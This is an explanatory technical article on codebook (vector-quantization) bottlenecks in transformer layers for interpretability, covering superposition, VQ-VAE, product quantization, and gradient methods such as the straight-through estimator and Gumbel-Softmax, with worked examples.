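# Vector-quantized codebook bottlenecks inside transformer layers

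## Hidden activations, superposition and vector quantization

A vector-quantized codebook bottleneck is a neural network layer that replaces a vector of continuous numbers with one learned vector, or the sum of a few, from a fixed list. Each learned vector is called a code, and the full list is a codebook. Researchers have built these layers into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, mostly hoping to make the network's internals easier to read and change. Most of the direct evidence on language models comes from one study. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) added codebooks to the layers of existing transformers and trained them further. The largest model in the study has 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards.

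### The path of a token through a layer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it estimates which token comes next. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, which has 1,024 numbers in the largest codebook model. Each position then carries a vector of the same width, called the residual stream. Every component of the network reads the stream and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus all the outputs so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

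A layer contains two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of vectors computed from their residual streams, and adds the result to the current token's stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feedforward block, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the block's neurons. The activation of a layer or component is the vector it outputs for one token.

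Written as equations, in a simplified form of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, a layer turns the stream $x$ into $x'$ in two steps:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h, \qquad x' = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

(This leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalization, before each block. Some models also run the heads and the MLP block side by side on the same $x$.)

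A model given the text "Lily lit a match and the" has to predict the next word. The stream at the last position begins as the embedding of "the", which contains no information about matches. An attention head may put a large weight on "match" and add a vector computed from that earlier position. The MLP block then receives a sum that includes both vectors, and may add another that makes "flame" more likely as the next word. Real heads and neurons rarely have such clear roles, but information does move through the model this way. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

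Training lowers the loss, which for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower is better for both. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. The 410-million-parameter model of Tamkin and colleagues, trained further on Wikipedia articles but without codebooks, has a loss of 2.41 and so a perplexity of about 11. An increase of 0.1 in loss raises perplexity by about 10 per cent, whatever the starting point.

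### Superposition

Writing down what each neuron responds to mostly fails as a way to understand such a network, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

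A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network tracks, such as "this text is Korean", though Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, concede that the term is hard to define satisfactorily. They assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$ if they need only be nearly at right angles.

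The smallest demonstration in "Toy Models of Superposition" trains a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When the features are present most of the time, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. The network can store more features when they are rare because rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with each other.

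The pentagon also shows why single coordinates become hard to read. Suppose the first feature points along the first axis. The other four lie at 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, and at full strength they contribute about 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 to the first coordinate. The ReLU removes the negative values, but a reading of 0.31 could still mean that the second or fifth feature is present, or that the first is weakly present. With thousands of features spread over a layer of neurons, the inputs that make one neuron fire will seem unrelated, like the citations and Korean text above.

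It is less certain how well this describes real language models than that the geometry is right. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on synthetic data and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". There is some evidence from larger models that features add up. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image transformer's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and got something close to its activation for a picture of both. They report that the effect held up statistically over ten further examples, but the experiment does not measure how many features share the space.

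One answer to superposition leaves the model alone and works on its activations from outside. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each activation $x$ of a frozen model as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are learned directions, more numerous than the neurons, $b$ is a constant vector, and the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero or positive. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero for any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from an MLP block with 512 neurons, and concentrated their analysis on a run with 4,096 learned features, which they found much easier to interpret than the neurons. The language model itself never changes. The features are a description of it, and the strengths remain graded: a feature can be on a little or a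 lot.

### Vector quantization

Vector quantization replaces a continuous vector with the most similar entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. Engineers in signal processing developed it to compress data. Take a codebook of four codes in two dimensions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The input (0.9, 0.3) has a squared distance of 0.10 to the first code, 1.30 to the second, 3.70 to the third and 2.50 to the fourth, so the quantizer outputs (1, 0). The input (0.8, −0.1) is also closest to (1, 0), with a squared distance of 0.05. Because both inputs produce the same output, nothing downstream can recover the difference between them.

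Anyone who has the codebook can recover the quantizer's output from the number of the chosen code, which takes two bits for the four codes here and $\log_2 C$ bits for $C$ codes. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of a quantizer as a trade-off between the number of bits per vector, called the rate, and the distortion, which is the average squared distance between input and output. A larger codebook uses more bits but lowers distortion if training places its codes well. The example measures similarity by distance, but a quantizer can also compare the angles between vectors and ignore their lengths, as the codebook layers of Tamkin and colleagues do.

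The design that brought learned codebooks into wide use in deep learning is the VQ-VAE, or vector-quantized variational autoencoder, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The VQ-VAE does so in three stages:

1. An encoder network turns the input into one or more continuous vectors.
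2. The quantizer replaces each of these with the nearest code in the codebook.
3. A decoder network, which receives only the chosen codes, reconstructs the input.

The encoder, decoder and codebook are trained together, which requires additional techniques because choosing the nearest code has no useful gradient. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, the encoder produced a grid of 32 by 32 vectors, and the codebook had 512 codes. This reduced each image from 393,216 bits to 9,216, a factor of about 43, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

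Two further results suggested that a model can still work reasonably well with such a tight bottleneck. The VQ-VAE needed at most 4.67 bits per colour value to encode a standard set of small images, against 4.51 for a variational autoencoder with the same architecture but continuous vectors. When the VQ-VAE compressed speech to a form 64 times smaller than the waveform, its reconstructions kept the words but changed the intonation. Van den Oord and colleagues concluded that the codes had kept the content of the speech and dropped low-level detail. This is useful for anyone who wants to interpret the codes, although reconstructing sound is very different from predicting text.

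### Moving the quantizer inside the network

A VQ-VAE is trained to produce codes that compress an image or a recording, but vector quantization can also be used outside autoencoders. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders* (2019) notes that a vector quantization bottleneck can go into any differentiable model. Codebook bottlenecks in transformers quantize the output of an attention head or an MLP block before it is added to the residual stream. Later layers then receive only the selected codes from that component and none of the finer detail in its activation.

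A sparse autoencoder can miss information that the model still uses, whereas the active codes in a codebook bottleneck are a complete record of what the component passed on. However, the network has to learn to work under this constraint, so anyone who studies the codes is studying a new network, usually one that performs slightly worse than the original.

There is also reason to doubt that the constraint will produce readable codes. Bricken and colleagues tried to eliminate superposition by building sparsity into the model, even allowing only one active neuron at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation uses a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and splits its probability evenly among the other three tokens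 the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

There is also pressure for features to share codes when a model has more useful distinctions to represent than codes. A codebook with thousands of entries reduces this pressure because many more features can have their own code, but it doesn't remove it. Tamkin and colleagues find codes that several features share. The design therefore doesn't guarantee clean concepts, and finding out whether a codebook yields them requires examining trained models.

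Tamkin and colleagues designed codebook features for interpretability. They want codes that a person can match to a concept by reading the text where each one activates, and can then activate deliberately to change what the model writes.

In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) quantize the messages that pass between parts of a network to improve generalization. These parts can be the positions of a transformer or the modules of a recurrent network, and they all share one codebook. The authors compare this to human language, in which two people with very different experience of cats can still communicate with the word "cat". They hypothesize that a shared set of symbols should help the parts of a network handle combinations that were absent from training.

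The discrete key-value bottleneck addresses forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills when it trains on new data. Träuble, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, place it after a frozen pretrained encoder. Each code pairs a key with a separate learned vector, called its value. The encoder's output selects the nearest key, and the decoder receives that key's value. Further training changes only the values that the current input selects, so what the model learned about dissimilar inputs stays unchanged. The original experiments classify images. *Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (2024) applies the method to text.

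## How a codebook replaces the output of an attention head or MLP block

Tamkin and colleagues give each quantized attention head or MLP block its own codebook, with $C = 10{,}000$ codes by default. The codebook layer processes each position in the text separately.

### From activation to codes

For an activation $a$ and codes $c_1, \dots, c_C$, the layer works in four steps:

1. It applies layer normalization, which subtracts the average of the vector's numbers from each of them and divides by their standard deviation.
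2. It computes the cosine similarity between the result and every code. For two vectors $a$ and $c_i$ this is $\frac{a \cdot c_i}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert}$, the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite.
3. It picks the $k$ codes with the highest similarities.
4. It adds these $k$ codes together without weights and outputs the sum.

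Tamkin and colleagues included the first step because it improved accuracy and stability. The following example leaves it out because in two dimensions it would turn almost every vector into (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The example uses a codebook of four codes, $k = 2$, and the activation (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Code | Cosine similarity to (3, 4) | State |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 / 5 = 0.60 | off |
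| (0, 2) | 8 / 10 = 0.80 | on |
| (−1, 1) | 1 / 7.07 = 0.14 | off |
| (1, 1) | 7 / 7.07 = 0.99 | on |

The output is (0, 2) + (1, 1) = (1, 3).

The activation's magnitude has no effect on this result. The vectors (6, 8) and (0.3, 0.4) point in the same direction as (3, 4), so they have the same four similarities and also produce (1, 3). In an ordinary transformer, a head that doubles its output doubles what it adds to the residual stream, and later layers can use the difference. With a codebook, the doubled output produces the same result, so later layers have no difference to use. Tamkin and colleagues also worry that a property that comes in degrees, like sentiment, fits badly into codes that are only on or off. They suggest that the network could use different codes for different degrees, or switch on several codes at the same or nearby positions.

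The output also loses much of the activation's direction. Every activation between 45 and 90 degrees from the first axis switches on the same two codes, and over the whole plane this codebook has only four possible outputs. The layer has no similarity threshold, so it switches on exactly $k$ codes even when none of them is a good match. The activation (−1, −2) has a negative similarity to all four codes, and the two most similar codes sum to (0, 1), which points almost the opposite way. A trained codebook with thousands of codes should seldom fail this badly, but a code can still be among the $k$ most similar without being very similar to the activation.

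The layer ranks each code separately, without measuring how well the sum of the chosen codes matches the activation. In the example, (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2) would have had a similarity of 0.98 to the activation, compared with 0.95 for the output (1, 3), but the layer did not choose (1, 0) because it ranked third. *Composite Quantization for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* describes a method for compressing vectors in large search systems. It also represents a vector by several elements, but draws them from several dictionaries and selects them so that their combination approximates the vector accurately. The codebook layer takes all $k$ codes from one codebook and relies on training to find codes that work well when added.

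### Where the codebooks go

The weighted average that an attention head takes over positions has 64 numbers in the largest codebook model, because 16 heads share a width of 1,024. The head then multiplies the average by a matrix, the output projection, to reach the full width of the residual stream. Tamkin and colleagues put one codebook on each head, just before this projection, so each code has 64 numbers. Since the projection is linear, projecting a sum of codes gives the same result as projecting each code and adding up:

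$$W_h \sum_{i \in S} c_i = \sum_{i \in S} W_h c_i,$$

where $W_h$ is the projection matrix of head $h$ and $S$ is the set of chosen codes. Each code therefore adds the same fixed vector to the stream whenever it is on.

An MLP block has a single codebook, applied to the block's output just before that output is added to the residual stream. Each code is a vector of 1,024 numbers. The neurons inside the block still take continuous values.

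A model with 24 transformer layers and 16 attention heads per layer needs 384 codebooks to cover every head. If $k = 8$, as in the model that Tamkin and colleagues study most closely, 3,072 codes are active for every token. At the default size, these codebooks contain about 246 million parameters, more than half as many as the original model. Codebooks on the MLP blocks contain the same total, since there are a sixteenth as many and their codes are sixteen times as wide.

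Each version of this large model has codebooks on either the attention heads or the MLP blocks. Only some of the smaller models have both. A good deal of the network therefore stays continuous, which limits what someone can see by reading the codes.

Tamkin and colleagues put no codebook on the residual stream itself because an uninterrupted stream matters for training deep networks. The embedding that starts the stream doesn't pass through a codebook either. If both the attention heads and the MLP blocks have codebooks, everything added after the embedding is a sum of vectors from fixed lists, so the stream can take only a finite number of values, though far too many to list. If only the attention heads have codebooks, each MLP block still adds an unrestricted continuous vector that the codes don't capture.

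Even when only the attention heads have codebooks, any information the model carries over from earlier tokens has to arrive as codes. If the text mentions a dragon and the model is to use this fact ten words later, at least one head has to activate codes that convey it. The model can then process the information at that position in its continuous part. If only the MLP blocks have codebooks, attention can move information between positions without this restriction, but the results of the MLP processing at each position are coded.

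### Grouped codebooks

Codebooks on MLP blocks worked less well than codebooks on attention heads, and raising $k$ helped less and less. Tamkin and colleagues got better results with grouped codebooks, which split the MLP output into 16 chunks of 64 numbers and give each chunk its own smaller codebook. The layer compares, chooses and adds codes for each chunk as before, then joins the 16 results end to end.

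The technique is a form of product quantization, which Jégou, Douze and Schmid developed in *Product Quantization for Nearest Neighbor Search* (2011) to search large collections of vectors quickly. Product quantization splits the space into low-dimensional subspaces and quantizes each one separately. For example, the activation (3, 4, 4, −1) can be split into (3, 4) and (4, −1). If both halves use the four codes from the earlier example, with $k = 1$, the first half is most similar to (1, 1) and the second to (1, 0), so the output is (1, 1, 1, 0). With two codebooks of four short codes each, the layer can produce 4 × 4 = 16 outputs, while an ungrouped codebook would need 16 full-width codes. In general, $G$ codebooks of $C$ codes each give $C^G$ combinations when each chunk uses one code.

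A grouped codebook is probably harder to interpret, though. The main grouped model uses $k = 64$ in each chunk, so 1,024 codes are active at every MLP block for every token, which is as many codes as there are numbers in the activation. The chunk boundaries are also arbitrary. If the network represents "this text is about football" as a direction involving all 1,024 coordinates, each chunk contains only a fragment of it, and a reader has to find the 16 sets of codes that belong together. Using one codebook per attention head avoids this second problem because the original model already divides the layer's attention output into 16 vectors of 64 numbers, the same size as the MLP chunks.

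Product quantization also works inside much larger language models when it doesn't have to act as a bottleneck. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), by the Intern-NCP Team, describes a model with 8.9 billion parameters that averages the internal vectors of four successive tokens and splits the result into 32 segments of 128 numbers. Each segment has a codebook of 128 codes, so the 4,096 codes allow $128^{32}$ combinations, about $2.7 \times 10^{67}$. The model predicts a summary of the next four tokens as a weighted mixture of codes and adds this prediction to its continuous token vectors. Because the codes only add information for later layers, the model's strong results are little evidence of how a network of that size would perform if codes replaced its activations.

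### Training

Tamkin and colleagues insert the codebooks into a pretrained model and then train the model and codes together, which takes less compute than training a codebook model from scratch. Their largest model began as Pythia 410M, an openly available language model trained on a broad collection of text. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles for 20,000 steps of 24 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 490 million tokens. To pass gradients through the discrete choice of codes, they use the straight-through estimator, which treats that step as the identity when computing gradients.

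The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

The training loss has two parts, the usual loss for predicting the next token and a reconstruction loss, which is the mean squared difference between the codebook's output and its input. The model needs the reconstruction loss because cosine similarity ignores length. If all four codes in the example were multiplied by ten, the similarities would stay the same and the layer would still pick the same two codes, but the output would become (10, 30). A quantizer that compares distances limits this growth, because a code that grows too long ends up far from every activation and the quantizer picks a nearer one instead. Cosine similarity sets no such limit, and Tamkin and colleagues found that codes often grew during training and made it unstable.

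The reconstruction loss restores a penalty on codes that grow too long. For the original codes, the output (1, 3) differs from the activation (3, 4) by 2 and 1, so the loss is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5. For codes ten times longer, it is 362.5. Both active codes receive the same gradient because the loss depends only on their sum. One step of ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 changes (0, 2) to (0.2, 2.1) and (1, 1) to (1.2, 1.1). The output becomes (1.4, 3.2) and the loss falls to 1.6. The two inactive codes do not change.

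Changing the network so that its activations move towards the codes would also make the difference smaller. Tamkin and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient, which treats the codebook's input as a constant when computing the gradient of the reconstruction loss. They found this important for avoiding damage to the network's abilities. The prediction loss can still change the activations, but only in ways that help predict text. The VQ-VAE, by contrast, includes a commitment loss, which pulls the encoder's output towards the chosen code. The loss that fits the codes in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* has a stop-gradient in the same place as Tamkin and colleagues' loss, so the codes follow the model's internal vectors without directly altering them.

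Grouped codebooks trained more stably and reached 4 to 5 per cent higher accuracy when the learning rate for the codes was ten times that for the rest of the model.

### Which network the codes explain

Because finetuning adjusts the original model's parameters as well as the codes, the codes describe what Tamkin and colleagues call "a new network rather than the original one". If a code activates on the names of months, that tells us about the codebook model, but the original may represent months in the same attention head, in another one, or across many. The two models share a starting point, so 490 million tokens of further training probably did not rearrange everything. But similar loss or similar text is weak evidence that two networks work the same way inside, and the bottleneck creates pressure to reorganize because the network must express in a few codes what it used to express in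 continuous vectors.

Freezing the original model and training only the codes would have avoided much of the problem, but the resulting models were much worse at predicting text. The objection is serious for someone who wants to know why an existing model gave a certain answer. It does not apply if people use the codebook model itself, but then that model's other drawbacks matter.

Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, criticize codebook features because the added layers slow the model down and make it less compatible with existing software. Their method forces a model to use only its $k$ most relevant neurons and attention units during training, then removes the mechanism after training, which leaves a standard transformer. They tested it on models with 3.6 million parameters. The method avoids permanent changes to the architecture, but it doesn't help explain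 an existing model, because the constraint shapes the network from the start of training.

Researchers can also use vector quantization to analyze a model without changing it. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses it to collapse redundant features in the residual streams of language models into a codebook of concepts. Human annotators could recover the model's prediction from visualizations of these concepts 78 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a clustering-based method. Such codes describe the original model, but like a sparse autoencoder, they can miss information that the model uses.

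A more ambitious answer is to train an interpretable model and tie it to the existing one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) do this for models in which nearly all weights are zero, which face the same objection as codebook models. They train the sparse model together with "bridges", small mappings before every attention and MLP block that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary dense model. They also run hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and train the sparse model so that the hybrids' predictions match the dense model's.

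Gao and colleagues then tested whether an edit to the sparse model carries over to the dense one. In a four-layer sparse model trained on Python code, they found a number that tracks whether a string opened with a single or a double quotation mark. When they changed it and sent the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, also worked, but less strongly. They call these results preliminary, and their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. A codebook model takes much less computation to make, and might be easier to link to its original because it starts from the same weights. Tamkin and colleagues built no such link, so any claim that the original Pythia model uses the same concepts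 as its codebook version would need experiments on the original.

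## How gradients are passed through the choice of a code

Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by working backwards from the loss through each operation, but no useful gradient passes through the choice of a code. Suppose the codes are 0 and 1 on a line and the input is 0.4. The quantizer outputs 0, and it still outputs 0 if the input rises to 0.41 or falls to 0.39, so the derivative of the output with respect to the input is zero. The same is true at every other input except 0.5, where the output jumps from 0 to 1 and has no derivative.

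Write $a$ for the quantizer's input, $q$ for the code it chooses and $\theta$ for a parameter that helps to compute $a$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q}\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}.$$

The middle factor is zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero and $\theta$ never changes. In a codebook transformer, gradients could still bypass the codebooks through the residual stream. But the weights that compute a quantized head's activation affect the loss only through that head's codes, so finetuning would not change them.

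### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator replaces the middle factor with the identity, so that the gradient at the quantizer's output goes to its input unchanged. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, named the rule and credited it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They applied it to neurons that output either 0 or 1. Van den Oord and colleagues adapted it to the choice of a code. In software it takes one line, which *DiVeQ* (2025) writes in the form

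$$\tilde q = a + \text{sg}(q - a),$$

where sg is the stop-gradient. In the forward pass the two $a$'s cancel and leave $q$. In the backward pass the second term is constant, so the derivative of $\tilde q$ with respect to $a$ is the identity.

The gradient from the straight-through estimator does not depend on what happens inside the quantizer. *SQuAT* (2026), a method for training models with quantized weights, states that quantizing a vector's direction and length separately has no effect on the gradient, as long as the estimator covers the whole operation. For the same reason, the estimator works for a codebook layer that ranks codes by cosine similarity and adds up eight of them.

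The copied gradient is not the true derivative of anything the network computes. Bengio and colleagues call this straight-through estimator clearly biased, and say its sign is right for a single layer of neurons but not guaranteed to be right when gradients pass through more layers. It still did best in their experiment on recognizing handwritten digits, in which 2,000 gating units decided which of 2,000 hidden units to use, with about a tenth of them on at a time. The network trained with it got 1.39 per cent of test digits wrong, compared with 1.60 per cent for the best network with ordinary continuous gates and 1.89 per cent for one trained with an unbiased estimator, whose gradient is correct on average. This was one small experiment, but a biased gradient can evidently be more useful than an unbiased one.

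### How the codes themselves learn

With the line of software above, the reconstruction loss of a VQ-VAE sends its gradient to the encoder and none to the codes, because $q$ appears only inside the stop-gradient. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore add two terms to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lVert \text{sg}(a) - q \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert a - \text{sg}(q) \rVert^2.$$

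The second term is the codebook loss and the third is the commitment loss. Both measure the squared distance between the encoder's output $a$ and the code $q$, but the codebook loss updates only the code, while the commitment loss updates only the encoder. For $a = 0.4$ and $q = 0$, the squared distance is 0.16. The codebook loss pulls the code up towards 0.4, and the commitment loss pulls the encoder's output down towards 0.

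Van den Oord and colleagues added the commitment loss because nothing else fixes the scale of the encoder's output, which can keep growing if the codes are updated more slowly than the encoder. *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2* (2019) gives a second reason, that the loss discourages the output from fluctuating between codes. The original experiments used $\beta = 0.25$, and values from 0.1 to 2.0 gave much the same results.

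A moving average can replace the codebook loss. For a fixed set of inputs, the best position for a code is the average of the inputs that choose it. Training sees only a small batch at a time, so the method keeps two running totals for each code $c_i$, a count $N_i$ and a sum $m_i$:

$$N_i \leftarrow \gamma N_i + (1-\gamma)\,n_i, \qquad m_i \leftarrow \gamma m_i + (1-\gamma)\sum_j a_{i,j}, \qquad c_i = \frac{m_i}{N_i}.$$

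Here $n_i$ is the number of inputs in the batch assigned to code $i$, and the $a_{i,j}$ are those inputs. Van den Oord and colleagues found that $\gamma = 0.99$ worked well. Suppose a code starts at 0 with a count of 1, and a single input of 0.4 is assigned to it in every batch. After one batch the code is at 0.004, and after a hundred it is at about 0.25. If no input is assigned to the code, both totals shrink by the same factor and the code stays where it is.

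*Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) shows that a simple moving average of this kind is the same as plain gradient descent on the codebook loss, with the averaging rate as the learning rate. The choice between the two therefore matters less than it seems to. Either way, the encoder needs the commitment loss to stay near the codes.

### An input that keeps changing codes

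The example with two codes shows how the copied gradient can go wrong. Keep the codes fixed at 0 and 1, start with an input of 0.4, and let the loss be the squared difference between the output and a target of 0.3. Code 0 is the better of the two, with a loss of 0.09 against 0.49 for code 1, and the quantizer already chooses it. The gradient at the output is $2(q - 0.3)$. With a step size of 0.1, straight-through training changes the input as follows:

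| Step | Input | Code | Loss | Copied gradient | Next input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.6 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.6 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.6 | 0.44 |

The output 0 is below the target of 0.3, so the gradient raises the input. The output stays at 0 until the input passes 0.5, and then the output jumps to 1, which is further from the target. The gradient there is larger and pushes the input back below 0.5, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Over every ten steps, the quantizer chooses code 0 seven times and code 1 three times. The average output equals the target, but the average loss is 0.21, more than twice what it would be if the input had not moved.

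The commitment loss adds $2\beta(a - q)$ to the gradient. While the quantizer chooses code 0, the total is $-0.6 + 2\beta a$, which reaches zero at $a = 0.3/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the input moves from 0.4 to 0.38, then to 0.364, and settles at 0.3 without leaving code 0. With the usual $\beta = 0.25$, the balance point would be 1.2, far beyond the boundary, so the input still crosses and ends up in a four-step cycle, with one step on code 1. In this example, only a $\beta$ above 0.6 stops the input from switching between codes. The threshold depends on the size of the main loss's gradient, and van den Oord and colleagues likewise say that the right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reconstruction loss.

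Letting the codes learn also helps. If the codebook loss moves code 0 with the same step size, the code moves up toward the input, and both settle at 0.3 even without a commitment loss. This works because only one input uses the code, whereas a code shared by thousands of activations can't match all their targets.

Huh and colleagues measure this kind of error by what they call the gradient gap, the difference between the gradient at the code and the gradient without quantization. In the example, the gradient at the input is $2(0.4 - 0.3) = 0.2$, while the copied gradient is −0.6, so the gap is 0.8 and the copied gradient has the wrong sign. If the gradient of the later layers changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the gap is at most $K$ times the distance from the input to the code. Here $K = 2$ and the distance is 0.4, so the gap equals this bound. Fang and colleagues derive a similar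 relation, in which the squared gradient error shrinks in proportion to the squared quantization error. Both results are reasons to keep activations close to their codes.

But a small gap isn't enough to aim for. Huh and colleagues warn that the gap also falls towards zero when a model uses only a few codes, since the encoder can then match them easily. In *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024) gave the encoder the unquantized gradient. They approximated it in one version and computed it exactly in another by running the network a second time without the quantizer. Both versions performed poorly on images. They think a likely cause is that the encoder then trains as part of an ordinary autoencoder while the decoder trains on codes.

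### Sampling a code with Gumbel noise

*Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices* (2025) divides the methods into those that keep the hard choice and approximate its gradient, like the straight-through estimator, and those that approximate the choice itself. The best-known method of the second kind is Gumbel-Softmax, from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). It treats the choice of a code as a random draw and then smooths the draw:

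1. The network assigns each code a probability $\pi_i$, for example a higher one for closer codes.
2. For each code it draws a random number $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$, with $u_i$ uniform between 0 and 1, and adds it to $\ln \pi_i$. Choosing the code with the largest sum would be the same as drawing a code with probabilities $\pi_i$.
3. Instead of choosing the largest, it gives each code a weight through a softmax with temperature $\tau$: $w = \text{softmax}\big((\ln \pi + g)/\tau\big)$.

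For the input 0.4, the squared distances to codes 0 and 1 are 0.16 and 0.36. If the probabilities are proportional to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the squared distance, they are 0.55 and 0.45. Suppose the random numbers are 0.5 and 0.1. At $\tau = 1$ the weights are 0.65 and 0.35, and the output is 0.35, a blend of the two codes. At $\tau = 0.1$ the weights are 0.998 and 0.002, and the output is almost exactly code 0.

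Gumbel-softmax replaces the choice of a single code with a randomly weighted blend of codes. The weights vary smoothly with the input, so ordinary backpropagation works, but the temperature is hard to choose. At high temperatures the gradients are smooth, but they belong to a blend that the finished model won't use. At low temperatures the output is nearly discrete, but the gradients are close to zero for most random draws and very large when two codes nearly tie. Training often starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually.

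Blending is itself a problem for anyone who wants readable codes, because the exact weights are continuous numbers that can carry information the codes were supposed to remove. Van den Oord and colleagues found this with a related method that also moves from soft to hard choices. When they trained from scratch, the decoder always learned to undo the softening, so no real quantization took place. A combined method prevents this by using the hard choice in the forward pass and the soft weights only for the gradient. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the combined method to fit simulations of random reactions, and reports that it works well there despite its bias.

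Few studies directly compare Gumbel-Softmax with nearest-code quantization inside networks, and their results conflict. Liu and colleagues, who quantize messages between the parts of a network, found that choosing the nearest code with a straight-through gradient did better than Gumbel-Softmax. They show this for a single task, in which a modular recurrent network adds a sequence of numbers.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) got better results from Gumbel-Softmax in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. They train sparse autoencoders and similar networks, whose features are only on or off, on activations from frozen language models. Their standard version uses a straight-through gradient based on the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth version of the on-off step. Gumbel-Softmax improved reconstruction further, but training could become unstable when gradients passed through the selection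 of the top $k$ features. They fixed this by splitting the features into $k$ groups and choosing the largest in each. Because this changed the selection rule as well as the gradient, it's hard to say how much each contributed to the gain. The instability matters for codebook features, which also select the top $k$ from one list.

### Changing what the encoder receives

Other methods keep the hard choice and try to improve on the copied gradient. Almost all of them were tested on images, with the quantizer between an encoder and a decoder, so the results may not carry over to language models with a codebook in every layer.

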